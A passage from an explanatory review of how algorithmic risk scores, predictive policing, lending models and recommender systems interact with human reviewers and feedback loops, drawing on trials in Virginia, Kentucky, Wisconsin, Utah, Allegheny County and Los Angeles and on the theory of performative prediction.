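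The Virginia study compared nonviolent offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for diversion. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion based on their scores. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

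Two randomised trials of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, give a cleaner estimate of how a score affects decisions. The tool rates the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the assessment for every case but showed it to the judge only when the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases and found that showing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

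*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a slightly updated version of the same data. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when it was withheld. Organisations that report only how often staff agree with a model can therefore greatly overstate its influence. The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than the judge's, mainly because they would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended.

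*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Utah trial, which covered 9,855 cases. Judges decided from paper files, usually with only a paragraph or two from the arresting officer about the circumstances. They released 18% of defendants without cash bail when they did not see the score and 24% when they did. Seeing the score raised agreement with its recommendation from 42% to 48%, a change about as large as in Dane County. But in Dane County the score moved some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool, so following it more often meant releasing more people.

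### For whom people make exceptions

Average compliance with a tool's recommendations can hide large differences between groups. Virginia's risk score rated young defendants as high-risk because they reoffend more often, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the probability of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, and their relative sentence length by 53%. The actual increases were 4 percentage points and 12%.

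The judges' exceptions protected young people from most of the score's effect. They also help explain why reoffending did not fall, since the judges were sparing some of the people most likely to reoffend. This is a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing, which a more accurate score would not settle. Simulations in the published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) show the same trade-off, in which strict compliance reduces incarceration overall but lengthens sentences for young people.

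Exceptions can also work against a disadvantaged group. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. The study found no statewide change in racial disparities, though it could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the score.

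The evidence from Kentucky is clearer. Before the 2011 reform, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Albright (2024) reported in an earlier draft of the same study that the recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If every judge had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because their scores were higher on average, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

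Most of this came from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. About three quarters of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect disappeared once Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to it. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. Suppose one judge sees 95 white and 5 Black defendants and becomes 20 points more lenient with all of them, while another sees 50 of each and becomes 5 points more lenient with all of them. Leniency rises by an average of 14.8 points for white defendants and 6.4 for Black defendants, a disparity that examining either judge alone would not reveal.

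In the Dane County trial, the Public Safety Assessment score may also have affected decisions about men and women differently, although it does not use gender. According to the published counts, the judge released 79% of women without cash bail when the score was withheld and 84% when it was provided, compared with 74% and 72% of men. The gap grew from about 5 points to 12, although a change this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. Imai and colleagues call their evidence on gender suggestive, and they found little effect on racial differences.

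### When human review works as a safeguard

Laws and company policies often require a person to review automated advice. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they ask people to do something the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. He also argued that promising human oversight makes a faulty tool look acceptable. On this view, an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. The Kentucky figures support Green, since the racial gap was almost three times as large with the judges' discretion as it would have been without it. Amsterdam's staff also checked each of Smart Check's flags, but the pilot's errors were still unequal.

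The best-known evidence that people can reduce a model's disparities comes from child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, screeners have had a score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates from administrative records. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of decisions and interviewed the workers. They estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 9%. Workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm could not take into account.

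That comparison is with a hypothetical rule, since the county never let the score decide alone. A smaller gap is also not necessarily better, because a missed case of abuse harms a child too. A technical fault provided evidence that the workers could recognise bad scores. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the model's inputs and displayed wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these with the correct scores. It reported that workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's advice after it was introduced, but that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

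The screeners' most obvious advantage was that they heard the caller's allegation, which the model did not use, so they had an independent reason to doubt a score that didn't fit it. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, made bail decisions in minutes, and for minor cases the phone call about the defendant was short. A reviewer with little time and few facts beyond the score has little basis for correcting it.

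People need the authority to disagree with a system's output in order to correct it, but that authority doesn't guarantee good corrections. Kentucky's judges had complete authority to depart from the recommendation, and they did so more often for Black defendants. They are also elected, and some may worry more than others about being blamed for a lenient decision that goes wrong. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's agreement to override the highest scores, which made disagreement harder but also meant that a second person considered it.

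As McKay explains, judges learn of a mistake only when they release someone who then commits a crime or misses a court date. Experience will therefore tend to make them harsher, and they cannot learn from it which of their harsh decisions were wrong. None of these studies experimentally varied information, time, authority or feedback, so the importance of these factors is inferred from comparing very different workplaces.

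Experiments with language models suggest that reviewers with no more information than the model had are easily influenced by it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The choices were hypothetical, and recruiters who have to work with the person they hire might be more careful.

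Professional training does not remove the problem. In another experiment from 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a course on using AI. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The doctors had the full description of each patient, but to catch an error they had to work out the diagnosis themselves, which the advice was supposed to make unnecessary.

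## Feedback loops when decisions determine the data

Developers may use records of a model's decisions to train its next version. This creates a feedback loop, in which the model's decisions change the data it is later trained on. A disparity that was small at release can then grow, persist or fade. A fairness check before release cannot show which will happen, because the data needed to tell do not exist yet.

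Predictive policing is the standard example. Software such as PredPol uses records of past crimes to forecast where new ones will occur, and police patrol the places with the highest forecasts. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported incidents, which residents call in, from discovered incidents, which officers notice on patrol. Officers can discover incidents only where they patrol, so these records have the same selective labels problem as Amsterdam's welfare investigations, and the problem recurs every day.

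### Patrols drawn from an urn

Ensign and colleagues imagine one officer who covers two districts, and an urn that holds red balls for the first district and black balls for the second. Each colour's share of the balls is the current estimate of that district's share of crime. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. The officer adds another ball of that colour only if they discover a crime.

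Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to either district. The right estimate is 50%, but the urn has no tendency to settle there. In the long run the share of red balls approaches a random number, drawn from a Beta distribution set by the starting balls. If the urn starts with r red and b black balls, the probability density of ending at a red share x is proportional to

x^(r − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1)

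If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the final share of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the final share of red averages 60% and is above one half about 98% of the time. So if the urn starts with records from a period when police patrolled the red district more, they will almost certainly keep patrolling it more, even though crime is equally common in both districts. Collecting more data this way doesn't help, because new records arrive in roughly the same proportions as the old ones. An officer who chose the district by tossing a coin would eventually learn that the rates are equal.

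Now let the rates be 10% in the red district and 11% in the black one. If x is the share of black balls, the next ball added is black with probability

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

This is larger than x whenever both colours are present, and at x = 50% it is 52.4%. The black share therefore tends to rise from every starting point. Ensign and colleagues show that it ends at 100% with probability one, so all patrols go to the second district even though it has only 52.4% of the crime.

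That result describes an endless run, and the urn approaches it extremely slowly. Each time the number of red balls doubles, the number of black balls grows on average by a factor of about 2.14 (2 to the power 1.1). An urn that starts with equal numbers would be 90% black only after the number of red balls had grown by a factor of 3.5 billion. Over any period that matters to a police force, the starting balls and early luck would affect the mix more than a one-point difference in crime. Larger differences take effect much sooner. With rates of 10% and 20%, the urn is 90% black once the number of red balls has grown ninefold.

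Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They compared the two districts with the most past incidents, where the estimates were 3.69 and 2.82 offences a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Based on its share of the estimated offences, the first district should have received 56.7% of patrols. In 1,000 runs of 1,000 days each, the urn converged on sending every patrol there.

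### What residents' reports change

Real systems also use reported incidents, which reach the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Write w for the weight of discovered incidents in the data, 1 − w for the weight of reported ones, and λ₁ and λ₂ for the two crime rates. The second district's long-run share of patrols, x, then solves

x = λ₂(wx + 1 − w) / [λ₂(wx + 1 − w) + λ₁(w(1 − x) + 1 − w)]

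The numerator is the expected daily addition to the second district's records. Discoveries require a patrol in the district, which happens with probability x, while reports arrive whether or not there is a patrol. Solving the equation for two pairs of crime rates gives the following shares.

| Weight of discovered incidents | Patrols to second district, rates 10% and 11% | Patrols to second district, rates 10% and 20% |
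|---|---|---|
| 0% (correct share) | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| 90% | 62.4% | 91.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

With equal weights, the error in the first pair shrinks from 48 percentage points to about one. In the second pair, the share of patrols sent to the district with more crime is still over six percentage points too high. Ensign and colleagues point out that the feedback loop does the least damage when districts have similar crime rates, which is also when a forecast is least useful.

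These figures are based on the assumption that residents report crime at its true rate in both districts. If people in one district avoid calling the police, the reports undercount crime there, and giving the reports more weight makes that error larger.

### Correcting the incoming records

Ensign and colleagues' remedy filters the records that go into the forecasting software without changing the software. When an officer discovers a crime, the force draws a second ball from the urn and adds a ball for that crime only if the second ball has the other colour. The filter thus discards 90% of the discovered incidents in a district that receives 90% of patrols, and 10% in a district that receives 10%.

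If an officer patrols one district on 900 days and another on 100, with a 10% chance of discovering a crime each day, the officer records on average 90 crimes in the first district and 10 in the second. After the filter, nine records remain from each, which correctly shows equal crime. In general, the chance of adding a black ball is x × λ₂ × (1 − x), and the chance of adding a red one is (1 − x) × λ₁ × x. The patrol shares, x and 1 − x, appear in both products and cancel in the ratio, so records accumulate in proportion to the crime rates, whatever the urn contained before.

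The filter discards 82 of the 100 records in this example. To solve the same problem, survey statisticians keep every record and divide each count by the chance of observing it (the Horvitz–Thompson estimator). Here, 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 both equal 100. Reported incidents don't need this correction because they don't depend on where the officer went.

In Ensign and colleagues' year-long simulations of PredPol itself, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct share. The corrected forecasts were still noisy, but they fluctuated around that share.

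The correction depends on the officer's choice being partly random, with known probabilities. A force that always patrols the places at the top of the list has no discoveries from anywhere else to reweight. The correction also depends on officers discovering the same fraction of crime everywhere. If they record twice as large a share of the offences they see in one district as in others, the corrected urn's estimate of that district's crime rate will be twice the true rate. The paper acknowledges that its remedy might fail once recorded incidents stop tracking true crime.

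### The Los Angeles trial

The most direct field test of what the urn model shows could happen comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) first reported the trial, and *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) later examined the arrests made during it. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm.

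Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from either the algorithm or a police analyst, selected at random, and the officers did not know which. The table shows the totals of the published counts for the three divisions, with one division's figures adjusted because it had fewer algorithm days.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
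|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the whole divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Share of these who were Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Share of these who were Black | 48.5% | 55.8% |
| Arrests per 100 reported crimes inside the boxes | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnicity of the people arrested, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled under the algorithm, but so did reported crime, because the algorithm chose places with more of it.

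The division-wide comparison was unlikely to detect a change in the boxes, which accounted for only 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days. There were few arrests inside the boxes, so a simple calculation on the pooled counts gives a wide range for the change in the Black share, from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 17. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large shift in who was arrested overall, but weak evidence about the places the algorithm selected. It also compared the algorithm with an analyst whose own choices may have been biased, and arrest records leave out stops and searches that led to no arrest.

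The trial is an even weaker test for a feedback loop. The two kinds of day alternated at random within the same divisions, so any distortion the algorithm's patrols caused in the records would have affected later days of both kinds, and comparing them cannot reveal it. The forecasts also used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, so the loop should have been weak under Ensign and colleagues' model. Brantingham and colleagues themselves think pessimism may be warranted if a force bases its forecasts on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion over.

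Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. The direction of the bias can differ between cities. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using the city's 2019–2020 crime records. In the simulation, police concentrated mostly in white neighbourhoods, especially downtown. Both predictive policing and conventional maps of crime hot spots produced a feedback loop. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster.

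### Five types of feedback loop

In the urn model, patrols change which crimes are recorded but not how much crime there is. A bank's decisions can change the applicants as well as the data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and distinguishes five types of loop by what the decision changes. The table applies each type to the loan model and shows which of Suresh and Guttag's sources of harm it can affect.

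| Type of loop | What the decision changes | In the loan model | Source of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system | People from a group with many refusals stop applying | Representation bias |
| Individual | The person's real situation | A loan pays for training that raises the borrower's income | Historical bias |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Measurement bias |
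| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | The bank sees repayment only for loans it granted | Representation bias |
| Outcome | The event that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement bias |

The urn is an example of an ML model loop, and the correction works because the police force knows how the records were produced. Reweighting records would not undo an individual loop, because the borrower's income really has changed and the data describe it correctly.

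Pagan and colleagues call a feedback loop adversarial when people change their behaviour to get a better decision. A loan applicant may open extra credit lines that raise their score without improving their ability to repay, or may pay off debts and become a safer borrower. A bank that treats both responses as manipulation would penalise the improvement it wants. Several types of loop can run at once, and all five types are possible in lending.

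Feedback loops can also reduce bias. In one of the paper's simulations, the system initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, but the data collected during use eventually corrected the error. Pagan and colleagues therefore consider it more useful to ask whether a system reaches a stable state, and whether that state is acceptable, than to label its loops positive or negative.

### When retraining settles

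*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical form to the question of whether a feedback loop settles. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. θ denotes a model's parameters, and D(θ) denotes the distribution of data that results from using that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes a single distribution D, whereas here the distribution depends on the model. The function that maps θ to D(θ) is called the distribution map.

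Suppose a model predicts one number, θ, and the average outcome is 10 + 0.5θ, so each unit added to the prediction raises the average by half a unit. If the developer minimizes squared error, the best prediction for any dataset is its average. A first model that predicts 0 produces an average outcome of 10, so the retrained model predicts 10. That raises the average to 15, the next model raises it to 17.5, and the sequence approaches 20. A model that predicts 20 produces an average outcome of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

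The distance from 20 halves each round: 20, 10, 5, 2.5. If each unit of prediction raised the outcome by 1.5 units, the sequence would be 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and so on without limit. If it lowered the outcome by one unit, retraining would alternate between 0 and 10 forever. The general condition for settling is

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The loss is the error score that training minimises; γ measures how sharply it curves around its minimum, and β measures how strongly a change in the data shifts its slope. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, and with ε = 0.5 the distance at least halves each time. Perdomo and colleagues constructed examples in which retraining never converges when any one of the assumptions fails.

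A sudden response can cause the same failure. If a navigation app forecasts a clear road and most drivers take it, the road jams. The next forecast then sends them elsewhere, and the road empties. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call such predictions self-negating and give a hospital example. A model predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted, staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays well. If the hospital then retrains the model without recording the extra care, similar patients will look low-risk and may lose the care that kept them well.

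Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to notice because the outcomes match them. In Fybish and Susnjak's second example, a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Comparing predictions with outcomes would make this one look correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers because the data collected at a stable point never provide evidence against the model, even if another model would do better.

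### Stable and optimal models

A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data its own deployment produces. In the example that settles at 20, the stable model is also optimal, provided the spread of outcomes stays the same. The stable and optimal models can differ when predictions also affect how predictable people are.

In a loan version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank has two equally common types of borrower. Its model predicts a default risk of 50% plus θ points for one type and 50% minus θ points for the other. Without the model's influence, the true risks would be 70% and 30%. But borrowers with a higher predicted risk pay more interest, which moves each true risk another 0.2θ points away from 50%. The model is stable when its predictions match the resulting risks, so θ = 20 + 0.2θ, which gives θ = 25. It then correctly predicts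 risks of 75% and 25%.

The optimal model has θ = 33.3. It predicts risks of 83% and 17%, while the true risks become 77% and 23%. Its predictions are exaggerated, but its average squared error is lower, 0.183 against 0.188. Outcomes close to certain are easier to predict, and pushing borrowers towards the extremes reduces the error by more than exaggerating adds to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, in contrast to learning. Here steering makes the bank's predictions more accurate but causes extra defaults among people who were already at higher risk, so a model that is optimal in the technical sense can be the less fair one.

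Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the influence of predictions is weak and the loss is well behaved. Optimal models are much harder to find. A developer can check stability using only the data that the current model produces, but, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains, checking optimality requires knowing how the world would respond to every other model.

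### A fairness rule that leaves a group worse off

The bank aims for low prediction error, which is a poor measure of what happens to borrowers. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled how a single round of lending affects borrowers. They assumed that a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score, a default lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged on average.

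Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses four on a default, so it expects a profit only if that chance is above 80%. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 10 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank lends first to the applicants most likely to repay.

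| Share of the group that gets loans | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 10% (most profitable for the bank) | +5.25 |
| 40% (best for the group) | +7.5 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | −3.75 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. It rises, peaks and can then fall below zero. In the example, lending to between 46% and 60% of the group does relative harm, meaning the group gains less than it would from a bank that simply maximised profit. Lending to more than 60% does active harm, because the average score falls.

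The bank may also serve a group nine times the size, in which 70% of people have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. If it must lend to both groups at the same rate, it will lend to 70% of each, because its profits from the larger group exceed its losses on the smaller one. This rule, known as statistical parity, lowers the disadvantaged group's average score by 3.75 points, while unconstrained lending would have raised it by 5.25. Requiring equal true positive rates, which here means equal lending rates among people who would repay, can also cause a decline, although Liu and colleagues identify settings where only equal overall lending rates do.

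Both rules can also help by moving lending from 10% towards 40%. The result depends on where the rule puts the group on its curve, which a fairness check on past data doesn't show, and on whether the repayment estimates are right. If the bank underestimates the group, so that people it rates at 50% would repay 70% of the time, the extra loans raise the average score. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of underestimation narrows the range in which fairness rules do harm. The rules are therefore safest when the bank underestimates a group, which is the situation people most often have in mind when they propose them.

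The model measures benefit only by changes in credit scores. A borrower who defaults may still have used the loan to pay for a degree or an urgent operation, and a refusal can do harm that doesn't show up in a credit score. Liu and colleagues tested their conclusions on FICO credit scores from 2003, but they had to assume how lending would change those scores.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses similar lending dynamics but reaches a result more favourable to fairness. It compares policies that weight the lender's losses and fairness differently, judging each on the population it creates. A fairer policy can end up with both lower losses and less unfairness if lending to a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point leaves that person less costly to the lender than refusing would. On FICO data, policies that gave fairness a small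 weight led to higher losses and more unfairness than some that gave it more weight.

However, their fairness measures count refusals, so they miss the harm to borrowers whose loans drive them into default. Liu and colleagues' warning therefore still applies. Valdrighi and colleagues also show that a lender that measures its performance by classification errors can score better when applicants become less creditworthy, because applicants who are very unlikely to repay are easy to classify.

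An alternative is to limit the later harm directly. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the loans that raise a group's average score most while guaranteeing the bank a minimum profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a method that trains the most accurate model it can while keeping measured later harm within set limits. Both require evidence of how past decisions affected people, which few organisations collect.

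### Where the theory departs from practice

The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that the data distribution depends only on the deployed model, not on what came before. This assumption fails in lending, because a default stays with the borrower after the bank has replaced the model. It also fails for the urn, whose balls record every earlier patrol. Researchers have extended the theory to cover such cases. In the version that *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) adopts, the next distribution depends on both the current one and the model.

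The framework also compares models only with other models. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) argues that it leaves out the case in which no model is deployed, so the effect of introducing one cannot be defined. Amsterdam, for example, had to choose between Smart Check and its caseworkers, a choice that a theory of retraining does not cover.

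De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, reject the search for an equilibrium. They argue that an organisation, its staff and its model keep changing together, so the institution should stay continuously involved. They mention two deployed systems where this happens. A Mexican social-services programme selects households for help, and that help changes the household profiles the system later receives. A clinic predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care, and its outreach becomes part of the histories used to train the next model. These examples show that the loop exists in practice, but not how strong it is or whom it disadvantages.

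De Unánue and Sobrino would judge a system by whether it has the effects its institution wants, compared with what the institution did before. This standard is more practical than stability. But once staff act on a model's output in every case, the institution can no longer observe its old practice. To make the comparison, it has to record the results of that practice before release or keep some cases outside the system.

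## Feedback loops when users leave or click

In the previous section's examples, the decisions of a bank or a police force determined the data. In many online services, users determine much of the next round of training data. They stop using a product that works badly for them, or they click on some of what they see and ignore the rest.

### Users who leave because of errors

Speech recognisers make more errors on minority accents, and people who are often misunderstood may give up on them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what happens when a company then retrains on the users who stayed. For each group,

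users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's error rate rises. In the simplest version, the share who leave each round equals the error rate, so a group with a 10% error rate loses 10% of its members each round.

Suppose that every month 100 people join from each of two groups, and errors drive away 10% of group A's users and 30% of group B's. Group A stops growing at 1,000 users, when its monthly losses equal its 100 newcomers. Group B stops at about 333. Group A ends up three times the size of group B, even though both groups were equally interested in the service.

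Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the data, and group B now supplies a quarter of the data instead of half. Suppose each ten-point fall in group B's share raises its error rate by four points and lowers group A's by one. The table shows the results after each retraining.

| Group B's share of the training data | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Users, A | Users, B | Average error, all users |
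|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 1,000 | 333 | 15.0% |
| 25% | 7.5% | 40% | 1,333 | 250 | 12.6% |
| 16% | 6.6% | 43.7% | 1,520 | 229 | 11.4% |
| 12% (no further change) | 6.2% | 45.2% | 1,611 | 221 | 10.9% |

The process ends at a model that is stable in the sense of performative prediction, but group B's error rate has risen by half. The company may not notice, since its total number of users grows from 1,333 to 1,832 and its average error falls at every step. The average falls partly because the people it serves worst have left.

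Treating users equally at the start does not prevent a feedback loop. Suppose a voice assistant speaks to everybody at one speed, and half its users want it one unit faster than it is now while the other half want it one unit slower. A user's loss is the squared difference between the assistant's speed and the speed they prefer, so everyone starts with a loss of 1. Each round, a share e^(−loss) of users stays, which is 37% at the start. This is Hashimoto and colleagues' example of estimating an average, with the speeds added here.

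If chance puts one group 1% above its balanced size and the other 1% below, retraining moves the speed by 0.01 towards the larger group, and that group's retention rises by about 2%. With more members and better retention, the number who stay is 3% above normal. Since only 37% of users stay, the group ends the round 1.1% above its balanced size. The imbalance grows by about a tenth each round, until the assistant suits only one group.

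### Training for the worst-served users

Developers of speech recognisers seldom know which group each user belongs to, so they usually cannot reweight the data by group. Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, does not need group labels. It trains the model for the worst mixture of users within a set distance of the observed mixture. The developers choose α, the smallest share of users they want to protect, and this sets the permitted distance at (1/α − 1)², measured by the chi-squared divergence. The worst-case loss is then an upper limit on the average loss of every group that makes up at least α of the data, including groups the developers have not identified.

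In practice, the algorithm sets a cutoff η and minimises the average of

max(loss − η, 0)²

Examples with a loss below the cutoff add nothing to the robust score, and large losses weigh heavily because the excess over the cutoff is squared. Suppose one model gives eight users a loss of 1 and two users a loss of 4, while another gives all ten a loss of 2. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average loss is lower, at 1.6 against 2. With a cutoff of 1, the robust score is 1.8 for the first model and 1 for the second, so robust training selects the second.

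Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier serving two groups that started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Under ordinary retraining, one group's accuracy in most runs fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With the robust method, that group's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

They also tried the method on text completion, using 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained ten systems, one ordinary and one robust for each of five mixtures of the dialects, and recruited 1,000 online workers. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system, rated the system from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers fed these answers into the departure model. For African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, but it made results slightly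 worse for Standard American English. That change in retention would double the size at which a group settles, according to the formula above.

Nobody in this experiment left a service. The researchers assigned the dialects, so a worker retyping African-American English did not necessarily speak it. The systems predicted each word only from the one before, a much cruder method than a modern keyboard uses. The workers' comments also suggest that they valued completing slang more than completing common words, so the error that training minimised was a rough guide to what would keep people using a service.

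The method is vulnerable to mislabelled or malicious data. Such examples also have high loss, so robust training gives them more influence, whereas classical robust statistics would discard them. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Why people leave determines which fairness rule keeps them

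Errors are only one reason users leave. A loan applicant may give up after a refusal, even a correct one. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows that a fairness rule preserves a group's share of users only if it equalises whatever drives people away.

For example, the loan model from the first section flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Suppose the bank refuses everyone it flags, refused applicants never return, and equal numbers of newcomers arrive from both groups. Group A then settles at 40% of group B's size. Dropping 300 of group A's 500 flags at random, as in that section, lowers its refusal rate to 20%, and the groups end up the same size.

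In a medical screening app with the same figures, where users leave after a wrong result, group A again settles at 40% of group B's size. But dropping the 300 flags, the rule that rescued group A at the bank, raises the group's error rate here from 20% to 38%, because the app now misses far more people who are ill. Group A then shrinks to 21% of group B's size.

Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version. If errors make users leave and the developer minimises average error, then requiring equal flag rates, equal false positive rates or a common threshold can let a group's share of users fall. Under their assumptions, a share that starts falling keeps falling, because the smaller group has less weight in the next round of training. Equal error rates avoid this and keep the groups' sizes in proportion to the number of new users each attracts.

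Keeping groups in proportion is a limited goal, though. In the first example, a company could equalise errors by raising group A's error rate to 30% as well. Both groups would then settle at 333, with group B no larger than before. Choosing the right rule also requires knowing why people leave. Zhang and colleagues had to make assumptions about that even when they tested their results on real income data.

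### What a recommender learns from clicks

A recommender system chooses which videos, products or posts to show each person, and it usually learns from what people click. It gets no clicks on items it did not show. If readers like two articles equally but the site shows one to more people, that article gets more clicks, and a system that counts clicks will show it even more.

The records mix what people prefer with what the system showed them, which *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) calls algorithmic confounding. An item's position on the page adds to the confounding. In the paper's simulations, an item's appeal is weighted by n^(−0.8), where n is its position, so a user picks the tenth item over the first only if it looks more than six times as appealing.

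A simulation study compared common types of recommender with an ideal one that knew what everyone would enjoy, using communities of 100 users with fixed tastes and adding ten new items each round. It measured the similarity between two users as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number at least one had chosen. When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the effect faded. When they were retrained every round, the excess similarity kept growing, with no matching gain in how much people enjoyed their choices. Users who got the least enjoyment tended to be the ones whose behaviour had moved closest to somebody else's. People with unusual tastes may therefore be harmed most, which an average accuracy score would not show.

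Testing on stored clicks favours the system that produced them, because a new recommender scores well by imitating the old one. Chaney and colleagues advise companies to record what they showed users as well as what users clicked. Companies can then weight the records by exposure, much as in the policing example. In a preliminary trial, this weighting served users better and made them less alike.

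### What random exploration can and cannot do

A recommender can also show some items at random, so that equally popular items get similar numbers of clicks. To gather this information, it would show some readers items that suit them less well.

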